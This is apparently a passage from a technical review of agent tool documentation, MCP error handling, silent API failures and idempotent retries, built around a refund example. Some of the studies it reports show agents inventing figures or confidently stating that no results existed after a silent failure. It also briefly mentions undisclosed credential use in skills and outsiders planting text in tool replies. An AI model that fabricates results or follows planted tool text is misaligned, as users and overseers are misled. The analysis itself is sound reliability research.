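The team's detection program caught 413 of the 428 inconsistent skills. In 212 of them, the code sent a credential, such as an API key, to an outside service, which the description did not mention. In another 91, the code put user input or the contents of local files into commands that the computer ran. Much of this may be innocent, since a program has to send an API key to the service that issued it, and the team did not try to judge intent. But these descriptions omit too much for anyone to write an accurate frame condition from them.

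Two reviewers read every skill, so the program's reported recall of 96.5% needs no reweighting. But each reviewer finished in about nine working days, or roughly one skill per minute, so they probably missed some subtle cases. Of the program's 15 known misses, 14 occurred because it searched for fixed patterns, such as a standard command for sending web requests, and overlooked code that did the same thing through another library.

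A strict frame condition would also forbid many of the 1,106 milder cases, which include undocumented logs, caches and settings files. Whether these matter depends on the rule a developer wants to prove. Writing a log file doesn't affect whether refunds exceed an order's price, but it could break a rule that customers' names must never be stored. Developers would do better to start from the rule, list the data it mentions and find out which tools can change that data, because a general inconsistency rate doesn't identify those tools.

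MCP's annotations would be a natural place to declare a tool's effects, but developers use them unevenly. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the annotations of 98,291 tools without calling any of them. A quarter of the tools had no annotations, but one publisher supplied 45% of the collection and annotated every tool. Among the other publishers' tools, 47% had none. Developers marked only 3.1% of all tools as destructive.

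Under MCP, a tool without annotations counts as destructive, so a cautious application would ask the user before calling it. But of the 25 open-source applications that Yao, Yang and colleagues examined in *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), 16 had no approval step by default for ordinary MCP calls. The researchers also paired each application with a sample of destructive tools, and in 60.7% of the pairs, a call would go ahead without anyone's approval.

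If every application asked for approval unless a tool's author had marked it as read-only or non-destructive, this share would fall to 5.4%. The remainder consists of destructive tools that their authors had wrongly marked as safe, so the applications would not ask for approval. The 5.4% is probably too low, because Yao and colleagues' program for finding destructive tools missed most of them. When they included an estimate of the missed tools and a wider set of software, the figure rose to at least 10.6%.

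### What wrong documentation does to agents

Poor tool descriptions can also make models worse at their tasks. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, removed parts of the documentation for the tools in 212 tasks. With no descriptions at all, GPT-4o's completion rate fell from 64.9% to 62.4%, and Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 62.0% to 56.9%. Removing only the parameter descriptions usually did more harm than removing only the description of what the tool does. The team suggests that a model can often guess a tool's purpose from its name and parameters, but not which values the parameters should take. Some services also accept a wrong value without returning an error, so the model may never discover its mistake. These are old models, and GPT-4o's drop of 2.5 points is only about five tasks, so the results are suggestive at best.

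False documentation could be worse than missing documentation, because it leaves no obvious gap for the model to fill. In *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 575 agent skills and confirmed 1,182 inconsistencies, with at least one in about two-thirds of the skills. These included conflicts between documents and code, between two documents, and between a skill and its environment.

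The team then built 49 tasks, each around one inconsistency from a real skill. They worded each request so that the most direct solution would run into the inconsistency, and wrote a program to score the result from 0 to 1. They also made a repaired copy of each skill, changing as little as possible. Three models each attempted every task three times with the original skill, three times with the repaired copy and three times with no skill.

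| Model | Score without skill | Score with original | Score with repaired | Followed the error into failure | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.534 | 0.741 | 0.877 | 30% | 27% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.498 | 0.707 | 0.792 | 24% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.689 | 0.870 | 0.893 | 12% | 56% |

A run counts as following the error if the agent failed the relevant check with the original skill and passed it with the repaired one. It counts as a recovery if the agent triggered the faulty behaviour but passed the check anyway. In most of the remaining runs, the agent failed the check with both versions, avoided the faulty part, or used it with no effect on the result.

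A flawed skill was still much better than none, and repairing it helped all three models on average. DeepSeek's gain could easily be chance, though, because its score rose on 13 tasks, fell on 6 and stayed the same on 30. Repairs also sometimes made results worse. In 28 of the 103 pairs of runs that failed with both versions of the skill, the agent failed more checks with the repaired one.

### Do counts of inconsistencies predict harm?

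Fan and colleagues argue that the number of inconsistencies in a skill is a poor guide to how much harm it will do, because an inconsistency causes harm only if the agent encounters it and acts on it. Agents read the skill in 97% of runs, but models varied a lot in how often they followed the errors. Those that followed them more often also gained more when the errors were repaired.

The type of inconsistency also mattered. Of the 97 runs in which an agent failed after following an error, 41 involved documentation that described something the code did not do. When the documentation and the code specified different behaviour, agents recovered in 13 of 18 runs. A reviewer who ranks skills by how many faults they have would miss these differences.

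This argument is plausible, but the experiment supports it only indirectly. Each task targeted a single inconsistency, so the experiment didn't test whether skills with more inconsistencies do more harm. It does show that the same set of inconsistencies can harm one model's performance much more than another's.

Two of the supporting results are also less informative than they look. Almost all the net gain from repairs came from runs in which the agent had followed the error, but this is partly true by definition, because those runs failed the check before the repair and passed it afterwards. The 97% contact rate comes from tasks that the team designed to expose agents to the fault. In ordinary use, many faults may never come up, which would strengthen the case against relying on counts.

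For frame conditions, the main weakness of Fan and colleagues' study is that it mostly excludes cases where the code does more than the documentation covers. They argue that these cases are typically benign, citing He, Li and colleagues. Most of the extra behaviour in that second study was mild, but more than 200 skills used credentials without disclosing it. A checker that scores only the task's result would also not detect an extra effect that leaves the result unchanged.

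All three models are small and inexpensive. Stronger models probably recover more often, but they can still fail. In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the same tasks with different skills or none. They confirmed 125 cases in which it failed with one skill but succeeded with another or without any. In 86 of these, the skill looked relevant but led the model to implement part of the task wrongly or leave it out. The team searched for failures across thousands of possible comparisons, so these cases show how skills can mislead a strong model but not how often they do.

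Recovery may also be harder with remote tools. An agent can open a skill's scripts on its own machine and find the fault, but with a remote tool it sees only the reply. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested six models in 1,920 trials. Agents noticed that something was wrong in 91.3% of the trials with an error message, but in only 58.8% of those with a wrong value in the right format. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so some of the 58.8% may have been lucky guesses.

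### Why recovery does not help a proof

A model that recovers from false documentation is more useful, but its recovery adds nothing to a proof that allows for any model behavior. Such a proof must cover every request the model could make, including those it would make if it followed the error every time. DeepSeek recovered in 56% of runs, but the proof would have to cover the same cases even if the rate were 99%.

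For the same reason, the proof still holds if a tool's description misleads only the model. Suppose the refund tool's description wrongly says that amounts are in euros, while the developer's contract correctly uses dollars. The model might convert $20 to euros and request the wrong amount, so the customer would receive too much or too little. But the scaffold would still check the request against what remains of the order's price, so total refunds would not exceed that price. If the developer had copied the mistake into the contract and the scaffold's check, total refunds could exceed the price.

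Recovery can come too late. If a refund also removes the lamp from order 1041, the order's price drops, and refunds exceed it as soon as the call finishes. The model might notice the new price at the next lookup and alert staff, but the shop would already have broken its rule.

Recovery would count towards a weaker, statistical guarantee, such as a claim that the rule fails in at most 1% of tasks. But the developer would then have to assume that the model recovers as often in real use as it did in testing. That assumption would be hard to defend when the recovery rate ranged from 22% to 56% across three models on the same 49 tasks. It would be even harder to defend if an outsider could plant text in a tool's reply, because they would choose text that makes recovery less likely.

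## Errors that are missing, misleading or inconsistent

Even a well-documented tool sometimes fails, and the scaffold learns of a failure only from the reply. A contract for the refund tool that allows for failure has two cases:

- If the reply contains a confirmation number, t′ = t + a.
- If the reply is an error, t′ = t.

The refund rule holds in both cases, but the proof now depends on the reply matching what happened to the money.

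### What a scaffold needs from an error report

A scaffold needs to know whether the call took effect, whether repeating it could help, and who can fix the problem. These facts vary independently:

| What went wrong | Did the refund happen? | Could repeating help? | Who can fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The amount was "20 dollars" instead of 20 | No | Only with a corrected amount | The model |
| Too many requests this minute | No | Yes, after a wait | The scaffold |
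| The login expired | No | Yes, after a new login | Whoever holds the password |
| The order has no room for the refund | No | No | Nobody, because the refusal is correct |
| The payment company's reply was unreadable | Unknown | Perhaps, but the customer might receive $20 twice | The shop |

Many error messages give advice that only a human developer could follow, which can keep an agent from finishing its job. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, collected 3,001 error messages from 150 popular MCP servers. Of these, 949 suggested a next step, and half of those steps depended on something the server could not know about the caller, such as whether it had a terminal. For credential errors, 62 of the 67 suggested steps required a terminal command, a configuration change or a web page.

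Xu and Wu gave five OpenAI models simulated tasks in which one call failed, and varied only the error text. The agents could only call tools. When a login had expired, they recovered in 82% of runs if the message stated only the cause, and in 84% if it also named the login tool. Adding a terminal command instead cut the rate to 45%. For GPT-6 Astra, the largest GPT-6 model, the command cut it from 75% to 6%.

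The results for rate limits are harder to interpret. Agents recovered in 59% of runs after the vague message "Operation failed." but in only 5% after an accurate rate-limit message. In the simulation, a repeated call succeeded at once, so agents did better if they retried without waiting. On a real service, stopping might well be correct. The 59% is also a little alarming, because those agents repeated a call without knowing whether it had already taken effect. In the simulation it never had, but a real refund might have gone through.

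### How MCP reports errors

MCP separates protocol errors from tool errors, which arrive in the result with the error flag set. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July specification, scaffolds should pass tool errors to the model. They may also pass on protocol errors, which the model is less likely to be able to fix.

*Errors*, a Model Context Protocol (MCP) guide for TypeScript developers, describes a tool error as a successful result in JSON-RPC, the message format that MCP uses. A monitoring program that counts only failed JSON-RPC messages would therefore miss every tool error, such as a payment company's refusal to issue a refund.

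The boundary between protocol errors and tool errors has changed. The Model Context Protocol specification once listed "invalid argument" as a protocol error and "invalid input data" as a tool error, although a badly formatted date could be either. A later proposal classified both as tool errors. A scaffold may still connect to older servers that report such mistakes as protocol errors.

The numeric codes in protocol errors have also changed. The Model Context Protocol (2026) base specification replaced −32002, the old code for a missing resource, with −32602, and scaffolds should still accept the old one. But the specification also uses −32602 in its example of an unknown tool. A scaffold may therefore receive either code for a missing resource, and it can't assume that −32602 means a resource is missing.

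Neither kind of error shows whether the call took effect. "API failure", one of the listed tool errors, could mean that the payment company declined the refund, or that it paid the refund and then sent a reply the shop's software could not read. A server's author can say which happened in the message text, but that explanation can support a proof only if the contract makes it binding.

### Six ways a report can fail

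Most web services use HTTP, which attaches a status code to each reply. A code of 200 means success, codes in the 400s usually mean a problem with the request, and codes in the 500s mean a problem on the server. Error reports can mislead a scaffold in at least six ways:

| Failure | Example at the shop | What the scaffold may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Success status with an error in the body | Status 200, with the text "refund declined" | The customer has the money |
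| Ignored parameter | A search for order 1041's refunds returns those of every order | Order 1041 has no room for another refund |
| Ambiguous empty result | A search for "completed" refunds finds none because the service calls them "settled" | Nobody has refunded the order |
| Partly successful batch | Two of three refunds go through, and the reply has one error flag | All three succeeded, or none did |
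| One code for several causes | Status 400 for a wrong amount and for too many requests | The amount is wrong |
| Several codes for one cause | A missing order produces 404 from one tool and 400 from another | The two problems are different |

Only some of these mistakes can break the refund rule. Suppose the scaffold calculates the total refunded by searching past refunds and adding them up. If the service ignores the order number, the total comes out too high and the scaffold refuses a valid request, but the rule holds. If the search wrongly returns nothing, the total comes out too low and the scaffold can approve an excess refund, as it did when get_order left out the last refund.

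An API that accepts batches needs a contract that covers each item. Suppose an agent submits three refunds and two go through. If the API returns a single error flag for the batch, a scaffold that keeps its own totals can only record three refunds or none, and both are wrong. The reply has to identify which refunds succeeded, and the contract has to guarantee that this list is correct.

### SilentProbe and the limits of schemas

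Ignored parameters and ambiguous empty results are especially hard to notice because the reply looks normal. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, studied both on live commercial services. They give the example of four calls to a people-search service, all of which returned status 200 and no error:

| Seniority | Company size | People found |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
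| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | Left out | 160,884 |

The service expects "vp" for a vice president and a comma in the range from 51 to 200. When given "vice_president", it matched nobody. The identical counts in the last two rows show that it ignored the range written with a hyphen. The second mistake is probably more dangerous because 160,884 is a plausible count, so it is less likely to raise suspicion than a count of zero vice presidents.

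Li and colleagues suspected that such failures occur where documentation states the accepted values only in prose. A validator, which checks requests against a schema, can reject "vice_president" if the schema lists the accepted values, but not if they appear only in a written description.

In an audit of 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public API documents, only 15.2% had a machine-checkable constraint in their schema, meaning a list of allowed values, a pattern, a format or numeric limits. Only 7.5% had a list of allowed values. In 40.1% of the documents, at least one constraint appeared in prose but not in the schema.

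Some of the other 84.8% of parameters, such as a customer's name or a search phrase, have no fixed set of legal values to declare. The audit found that 0.3% of parameters had a list of values stated only in prose, 1.6% had a format stated only in prose, and 0.5% had a numeric limit stated only in prose. These figures are probably low, because the program that searched the descriptions was deliberately conservative. Prose-only constraints are therefore common across documents but fairly rare among individual parameters. On Monid, a commercial platform that gives agents access to many vendors' services, 2.4% of 1,966 parameters had prose-only lists of values, eight times the rate in the audit. Li and colleagues suggest this is because people write descriptions for agents by hand, while software generates many public schemas from code that already contains the list.

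### Probing live services

Next, the team tested whether the form of a constraint predicts how a service fails. For each parameter they compared three calls:

- C, a base call without the parameter
- A, the same call with a valid value
- B, the same call with an altered value that a model might plausibly write, such as "vice_president" for "vp"

The team compared the number of results and the first five rows. If B matched A, the service had understood the altered value. If B matched C, it had discarded the value. If B was empty and A was not, the failure was a silent empty result. If B differed in any other way and the service had not returned an error, it had reinterpreted the value. The team made each base call twice to measure how much results varied between identical calls.

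The comparison works only if a valid value visibly changes the results. Of 135 parameters, the team excluded 42 that had no visible effect and 22 for which the service rejected the supposedly valid value. This left 71 parameters from 27 vendors and 219 altered calls. The services understood 47 of the altered values. The rest divided sharply:

| Where the constraint appears | Error reported | Silent failure |
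|---|---|---|
| In the schema | 111 | 0 |
| Only in prose | 17 | 44 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the form of the constraint, rather than the vendor, predicts whether a bad call produces an accurate error. The top row of the table is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The team called every vendor through Monid, whose validator produced 110 of the 111 errors before the calls reached the vendor. A validator with a list of legal values naturally rejects any others. The experiment therefore shows little about how those vendors would have handled the same mistakes if called directly.

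The bottom row is more informative. Its altered values passed the validator, and 44 of the 61 then failed at the vendor without returning an error. The true share may be higher, because the service may always ignore some of the 42 parameters that had no visible effect. But the sample covers only cheap, read-only services on one platform, and the team is affiliated with the company that runs that platform. The experiment did not test any tool that moves money.

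All 113 of the validator's rejections named the parameter and listed its legal values, which is enough for a model to correct the call. All 14 of the vendors' own rejections contained only "Invalid input: HTTP 400". One vendor sent the same status when it received too many requests, so the team repeated every rejected call to find out whether the input was invalid or they had sent too many requests. Repeating a search is harmless, but a scaffold could not safely repeat a refund request.

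### What agents do with a silent failure

In the third part of the study, twelve models received tasks in ordinary English, and the team sent the resulting calls to the live services. The three parameters under test had no constraints in their schemas. For two of them, the description listed every accepted value, and the models failed on 9 of 178 attempts. For the third, a person's department, the description gave one example, "executive", out of 18 accepted values, and the models failed on all 88 attempts.

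The team chose tasks for which the service didn't accept the obvious word, so the 88 failures can't be used to estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use. For example, the service files information security staff under "it". On two other vendors' services, none of the models' 355 calls silently returned an empty result. One of these services expected standard language codes, such as "en", which the models already knew.

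The other service, which sold cars, described a car's condition as "used or new" but also accepted "cpo", for certified pre-owned. When the task asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models chose "used" in all 23 calls and received plausible listings of the wrong cars. The three-call comparison cannot detect this, because "used" is a valid value and the service applied it correctly.

The team also ran 192 tasks through to a final answer, and 94 ended with an empty result. In 11 of these, the model retried but never found the accepted value. One model dropped the filter and received 42.6 million records. Most of the 94 answers were hedged, but 41% stated or suggested that no such people existed. One read, "There are no people working in engineering roles at US companies." In about 12% of the answers, some of which are also in the 41%, the model invented a figure.

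### Moving the constraint into the schema

Li and colleagues then added a list of the accepted departments to the schema and left everything else unchanged. Failures fell from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89. A similar change for the car service reduced wrongly weakened requests from 23 of 179 to 0 of 176. Models wrote a value outside the list in only 3 of 395 calls, and a validator could have caught those.

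This is a large effect for a small change, but a valid value can still be wrong for the request. The department list, which the team recovered by trial and error, included "it" and "product" but nothing for engineering. A model looking for engineers would have to pick the nearest department, and the results might contain few engineers. This would still count as a success in the experiment if the service applied the value and returned some rows.

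Listing the accepted values in the schema has a more definite benefit for a proof, because the list becomes a precondition that the scaffold can check before each call. If the values appear only in prose, a developer has to find them and copy them into the contract, or "vice_president" will count as a legitimate argument in the proof.

### The same failures in public research APIs

The problem also occurs outside Monid. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested 15 public APIs for genes, chemicals, scientific papers and other research data, and found at least one silent failure in 11 of them. Ten ignored a plausible but wrong filter name and returned the unfiltered count with status 200. For example, the chemistry database ChEMBL reported 2,921,148 matches when the correct number was 4,225.

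Three APIs discarded a filter without returning an error if its value contained a typo. Six of the 14 that the team could test for page size returned fewer records than the caller had requested, also without an error. Short pages are a particular danger for the refund rule, because a scaffold that adds up only the first page of past refunds will get a total that is too low.

The team gave seven open-weight models documentation with a wrong filter name for nine of these APIs. The models reported wrong counts in 89.8% of runs, compared with 57.8% for three GPT-5.6 models. With correct documentation, the open-weight models were right 92.1% of the time, so the wrong filter name caused most of their errors.

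Comparing parameter names with the API's published list before each call reduced the open-weight models' wrong answers to 21.0%. The check covers only names, not values, so when the documentation gave the right parameter but the wrong date format, every answer was still wrong. It also cannot inspect filters that an API expects inside one long query string.

### What MCP bug reports reveal

Bug reports give a different view because they record what developers noticed and fixed. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) assigned 419 labels to 407 reports from MCP projects. Only three labels were for unclear errors or badly handled exceptions. Five were for tools that logged an operation as successful when it had not had the intended effect, sometimes because the tool had ignored a parameter. Fourteen were for mismatches between a tool's parameter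 schema and its actual inputs.

These numbers are small, but a silent failure leads to a bug report only if somebody notices it. Taraghi and colleagues surveyed 41 practitioners and found that more respondents had met faults in the handling of tool responses (66.67%) than any other fault. This category includes oversized and badly formatted replies as well as poor error reports, so the figure does not measure error reporting alone.

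*A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) analysed 833 reports and found similar problems. In one note-taking server, a search path with underscores returned nothing even though matching notes existed, because the server used a different format internally. Another server reported a missing prompt as an internal error, although the mistake was in the request. In the paper's survey of 55 developers, 67% had encountered faults in passing on a tool's result, a category that includes success replies after a tool has failed.

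Neither study measures how often a call fails this way, but both suggest that the error categories in the specification are only as reliable as each server's code. Owotogbe and colleagues advise developers to validate inputs against the declared schema before running a tool, and to keep protocol errors and tool errors separate. They also describe settings that a server accepts but does not enforce, so a default applies instead.

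### A misspelled currency field

A default can be expensive when the tool moves money. Suppose the shop starts selling in Japan and adds an optional currency field to the refund tool, with US dollars as the default. The field is called "currency" in the input schema but "currancy" in the prose description. A customer in Osaka has paid ¥6,000 for order 2207 and asks for ¥3,000 back. The model uses the spelling in the description.

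| Step | Contract on types | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The model requests order "2207", amount 3000, currancy "JPY" | The order is text and the amount is a number. The schema allows extra fields | The request passes |
| The scaffold checks the limit | Both amounts are numbers | 3,000 ≤ 6,000, so it approves the request |
| The shop's server reads the request | The currency is optional, and the default is a valid code | It ignores "currancy" and selects dollars |
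| The server checks its own limit | Both amounts are numbers | It also compares 3,000 with 6,000 |
| The payment company receives 3000 and "USD" | A number and a valid currency code | It sends $3,000 |
| The server replies with "R-8120" and 3000 | Text and a number, as the output schema requires | The scaffold accepts the reply |

The model then tells the customer that ¥3,000 is on its way. At 150 yen to the dollar, the shop has actually paid ¥450,000, or 75 times the price of the order.

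A verifier could correctly prove that no step receives a value of the wrong type. But the contract that protects the shop states that the total refunded rises by ¥3,000, which is false. Nothing in the reply contradicts that statement, because the reply contains the expected number, 3000, and omits the currency.

The shop could prevent this by making the currency field compulsory. The scaffold or the server would then reject the request for the missing field before any money moved. The shop could also set "additionalProperties" to false so that the schema rejects unknown fields, which an ordinary object schema in MCP accepts by default. Including the currency in the reply would help the scaffold detect the mistake, but only after the payment.

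The scaffold's check on field names would miss a misspelled name if the schema contained the same misspelling as the description. The server would then have to reject the unknown field, and many servers don't. When Li and colleagues sent an undeclared parameter to five services, one rejected it and the other four ignored it and returned normal results.

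## Retries that repeat an action

Suppose the scaffold requests the $20 refund on order 1041 and gets no reply within its time limit. This is an ambiguous failure, because the call has ended without showing whether it took effect. The scaffold gets the same timeout whether the request never reached the shop, the shop paid the refund but the reply was lost, or the shop is still processing the request.

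Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, list what each possible reaction leads to. Applied to the refund, their table gives the number of payments once everything has settled:

| What the scaffold does next | Request never arrived | Paid, but reply lost | Still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the request again | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Gives up | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sends it again with the original idempotency key | 1 | 1 | 1 |

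An idempotency key is a label that the caller sends with a request so that the server can recognise a repeat and not act again. Without one, the scaffold has to choose a row of the table without knowing which column applies, and neither of the first two rows is right in every column. The shop executes the request at least once if the scaffold keeps sending it until a reply arrives, and at most once if the scaffold never repeats it. AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* describes both of these as relatively simple and exactly-once execution as harder.

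At-most-once execution is enough to satisfy the shop's rule, because the proof requires only t′ ≤ t + a, but some customers would never get their money. The caller also can't guarantee at-most-once execution alone, because a network layer between the scaffold and the shop may deliver a single request twice.

### Why checking first is not enough

The scaffold could look up the order before it repeats the request. An up-to-date lookup prevents a duplicate if the request succeeded and only the reply was lost, but it cannot rule one out if the request is still running. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves this by comparing two situations. In one, the request is lost for good, and in the other, it takes effect after a delay δ. A scaffold that always completes the task in the first situation must resend the request by some time T. The second situation looks identical until the refund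 appears in the records, so if δ is long enough, the scaffold resends there too and the customer receives two refunds.

A scaffold that knows the maximum delay δ can wait that long and then check whether the action took effect, but few APIs document a maximum. In Li's simulations with a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds led to the action happening exactly once in 99% of runs. When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour achieved this in only 84% of runs, and the average task took 50 minutes.

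### How many extra refunds retries cause

Suppose 1% of replies get lost after the shop has paid, and a library in the scaffold makes up to three attempts. Out of 10,000 calls, 100 lead to a second attempt, and one of those leads to a third:

10,000 × (0.01 + 0.01²) = 101 extra executions

If every refund is $20, the shop loses $2,020. This assumes that timeouts are independent, which is optimistic. If the shop's server is slow for ten minutes, or the time limit is shorter than a refund normally takes, the repeats will time out as well. When all three attempts time out, the same 100 calls cause 200 extra refunds.

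Agents make this worse because several layers may retry. The library might make three attempts. The workflow system around it might make four, the default for a failed step according to Vercel's *What is idempotency*. The model might then see an error and request the refund again. One intended refund could be paid 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 times, and 100 such calls would cause 2,300 extra refunds. If losses were independent, the extra layers would add almost nothing to the 101, so an average taken on a good day is little help in predicting how many extra refunds a bad day would cause.

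The scaffold's price check doesn't prevent repeated refunds if the library retries beneath it. The check runs once, the shop pays three times, and refunds on order 1041 reach $75. If the shop's server also checked the price, it would refuse the second $20 refund. But because that check only limits the total, it would still allow a duplicate $10 refund, which would bring the total to just $35.

### How a server handles an idempotency key

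A server that supports keys needs to do roughly the following:

1. Look up the key among those it has already seen from this customer.
2. If the key is new, lock it, so that a second copy arriving at the same moment cannot also start.
3. If the key is not new, compare the request with the original and reject it if they differ.
4. Execute a new request.
5. Store the response with the key and release the lock.
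6. When an identical request arrives with the same key, return the stored response and do nothing else.

Without the lock in step 2, two copies could both find the key unused and both pay. If the server crashes between steps 4 and 5, after paying but before storing the response, a repeat looks like a new request.

*When AI Agents Commit* (2026) closes this gap by recording the request's identifier in the same database transaction as the effect, so either both are saved or neither is. A simultaneous duplicate waits for the first copy to finish. If the first copy succeeds, the duplicate gets the stored receipt. If the first copy fails, the duplicate may execute. This works when the effect is a change in the server's own database. The shop's refund takes place at a payment company, so the shop cannot put the refund and the identifier in one transaction. It has to send the payment company a key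 as well, and use the same key on every retry.

With keys, the refund tool's contract changes. Let k be the key:

- **Precondition:** k is new, or the service still remembers k and the request is identical to the first one sent with it.
- **Postcondition:** if k was new, t′ = t + a. Otherwise t′ = t.

If n copies of a request for amount a arrive without a key, the total rises by n × a. With a key, it rises by a whether one copy arrives or many, so the refund rule holds no matter which layer sent the copies. The contract has to include this guarantee, as IronFleet's missing exactly-once clause showed. The server also has to honour the key, and a server that ignores unknown fields may ignore it.

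### Where services differ

Idempotency keys have no finished standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, announced the first version of a working-group draft in July 2021 (*I-D Action*, 2021). The latest draft, version 08 of *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026), is dated 22 October 2026 and expires in April 2027 unless the group renews it.

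Meanwhile, companies have written their own rules. The table compares the draft with monday.com's *Idempotency*, from a maker of project-management software, and two payment companies' pages, Stripe's *Idempotent requests* and Elements' *Idempotent Requests*:

| | monday.com | Stripe (API v1) | Elements | IETF draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long keys last | 30 minutes | At least 24 hours | 72 hours | The service decides and must publish its policy |
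| Which responses the service stores | Successes only | Successes and errors, once execution has begun | Successes and errors, once execution has begun | Left to the service |
| A simultaneous duplicate | Error 409, retry later | Error 409, retry later | Refused, retry later | Error 409 |
| The same key with a changed request | Not stated | Error | Error | Error 422 |

Other services' time limits vary even more. Lead Bank keeps keys for 48 hours, and Amazon Pay keeps them indefinitely. Checkout.com's *Idempotency* page lists 24 hours for real payments but only 120 seconds in the sandbox where developers test. A retry after five minutes would pay twice in testing but only once in production. This is safer than the reverse, but a developer could easily conclude that the same retry would also pay twice in production.

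Which responses a service stores probably matters most. Suppose a service pays a refund, crashes while preparing the reply and returns error 500. Under Stripe's v1 rule, a repeat with the same key returns the same 500. The customer isn't paid twice, but the response doesn't show whether the refund went through. Under monday.com's rule, any unsuccessful response frees the key, so the repeat runs the refund request again. This is helpful if failed requests never have any effect, but the documentation doesn't guarantee that.

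monday.com still recommends using a key when retrying after a 500-type error. Under its own rules, the key then helps only if the request succeeded and something else, such as a proxy, produced the error. That does happen. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (2026) describes an incident on 1 May 2026, in which an outside system triggered a run of an agent service. The run started, but a proxy returned error 502, and eight seconds later the outside system sent the same request again. The developers' fix was to remember each combination of sender and request for 30 seconds and return the original response to any repeat.

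Callers can't see some of the conditions that determine whether a retry repeats an action. monday.com doesn't store responses that are empty or larger than 1 MB, or any response once a user has exceeded a storage budget, so retrying in these cases runs the request again. It does store a successful HTTP response that contains errors in its body, so retrying with the same key returns those errors for half an hour. A contract saying that a request with the same key never runs twice would be false unless it listed each exception.

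Retry rules can differ even between versions of one company's API. When a client retries a failed request in version 2 of Stripe's API, Stripe tries to complete the failed work and sends an updated response instead of the old error. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* gives a retry window of 30 days instead of 24 hours.

### A refund approved too late

Many developers would want a person to approve any repeated payment. This sensible precaution can cause the duplicate it is meant to prevent. Suppose the shop's refund service keeps keys for 30 minutes, as monday.com does:

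| Time | What happens | Total refunded on order 1041 |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The scaffold requests $20 with key K. The service pays and stores its response, but the reply gets lost | $35 |
| 10:01 | The scaffold asks a manager whether it may try again | $35 |
| 10:30 | The service forgets K | $35 |
| 10:45 | The manager approves, and the scaffold sends the identical request with K | $55 |

The service behaved as documented, because an expired key counts as new. The scaffold broke the precondition by retrying with an expired key. If the developer's contract had left out the time limit, the proof would have allowed the retry.

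Stripe's guidance advises callers to retry an unresolved request only within 24 hours of the first attempt, with the same key and parameters. After that, they should look up the payment and check Stripe's records and event notifications instead of retrying with the old key or a new one, and contact support if the outcome is still unclear. A scaffold can enforce the time limit by saving the time of the first attempt with the key and checking how long ago it was immediately before sending a retry, rather than when it asks for approval. The shop could also have the manager approve the refund before the first attempt, so that no retry has to wait for a person.

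Expiry can cause a duplicate even when the scaffold retries promptly. Suppose the original request gets stuck in a queue before it reaches the service. The scaffold repeats it at 10:02 and the service pays. The key expires at 10:32. The original arrives at 10:50, so the service treats it as new and pays again. This is presumably rare, but proving that duplicates cannot happen requires assuming that no copy of a request arrives after its key has expired.

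### Retry bugs in ordinary software

Programmers had trouble with retries long before agents. Stoica, Sethi and colleagues (2024), in *If At First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try, Again...?*, studied 70 retry bugs in eight widely used open-source programs, including the database HBase and the message system Kafka. Developers were wrong about whether to retry in 36% of cases, about when or how often to retry in 33%, and about how to retry safely, for example without leaving half-finished work behind, in 31%. In one bug, the data-warehouse program Hive treated a cancelled task as a failure and put it back in the queue. An agent that made the same mistake with a refund would pay it even though someone had cancelled it.

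The programs' own tests rarely caught such bugs. Almost 10% of the tests ran code that could retry, but the temporary errors that trigger a retry hardly ever occurred during testing. At most 0.5% of the tests simulated one. The team built a tool, Wasabi, which injects errors into existing tests and also analyzes the source code, partly with GPT-4. It found 109 new bugs, 42 by testing and 87 by analyzing the code, with 20 of them found both ways.

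*Push-Button Reliability Testing for Cloud-Backed Applications with Rainmaker*, by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023), is closer to an agent's situation because it concerns programs that depend on someone else's service. Rainmaker sits between an application and the cloud. It either blocks a request and returns an error, or lets the request through and delays the reply until the application times out. It found 73 bugs in 11 applications. Developers confirmed 55 of the bugs and fixed 51.

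Two of these bugs came from retries that the applications' developers had not written. Microsoft's Orleans, a framework for distributed programs, requested one message from a cloud queue. When the reply timed out, Microsoft's client library repeated the request, and each repeat removed another message. The library could empty the queue and then report that it was empty. In Microsoft's BotBuilder, the library repeated a request to create a log file and got an error because the file already existed. BotBuilder wasn't written to handle this error and stopped saving the remaining logs.

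Retry rules also differ between versions of a library. Chen and colleagues report that Azure's storage library for .NET once repeated requests only after codes 429 and 503, which indicate a busy service. Version 12.3.0 added 408, 500, 502 and 504. If a refund library made the same change, a routine upgrade could cause duplicate payments even if the scaffold's code stayed the same.

### What agents do after an ambiguous failure

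Li's study is the largest measurement of this problem in agents, with 25,930 runs of nine models on six simulated services. Li injected faults into the services and compared the agents' work with a complete record of what had taken effect. In the ordinary version, only two of the eleven kinds of write that needed protection accepted a key. Li then ran four of the models again with services that accepted keys on every such write. These are the shares of runs with a duplicate:

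| Fault | Ordinary services | Keys accepted on every write |
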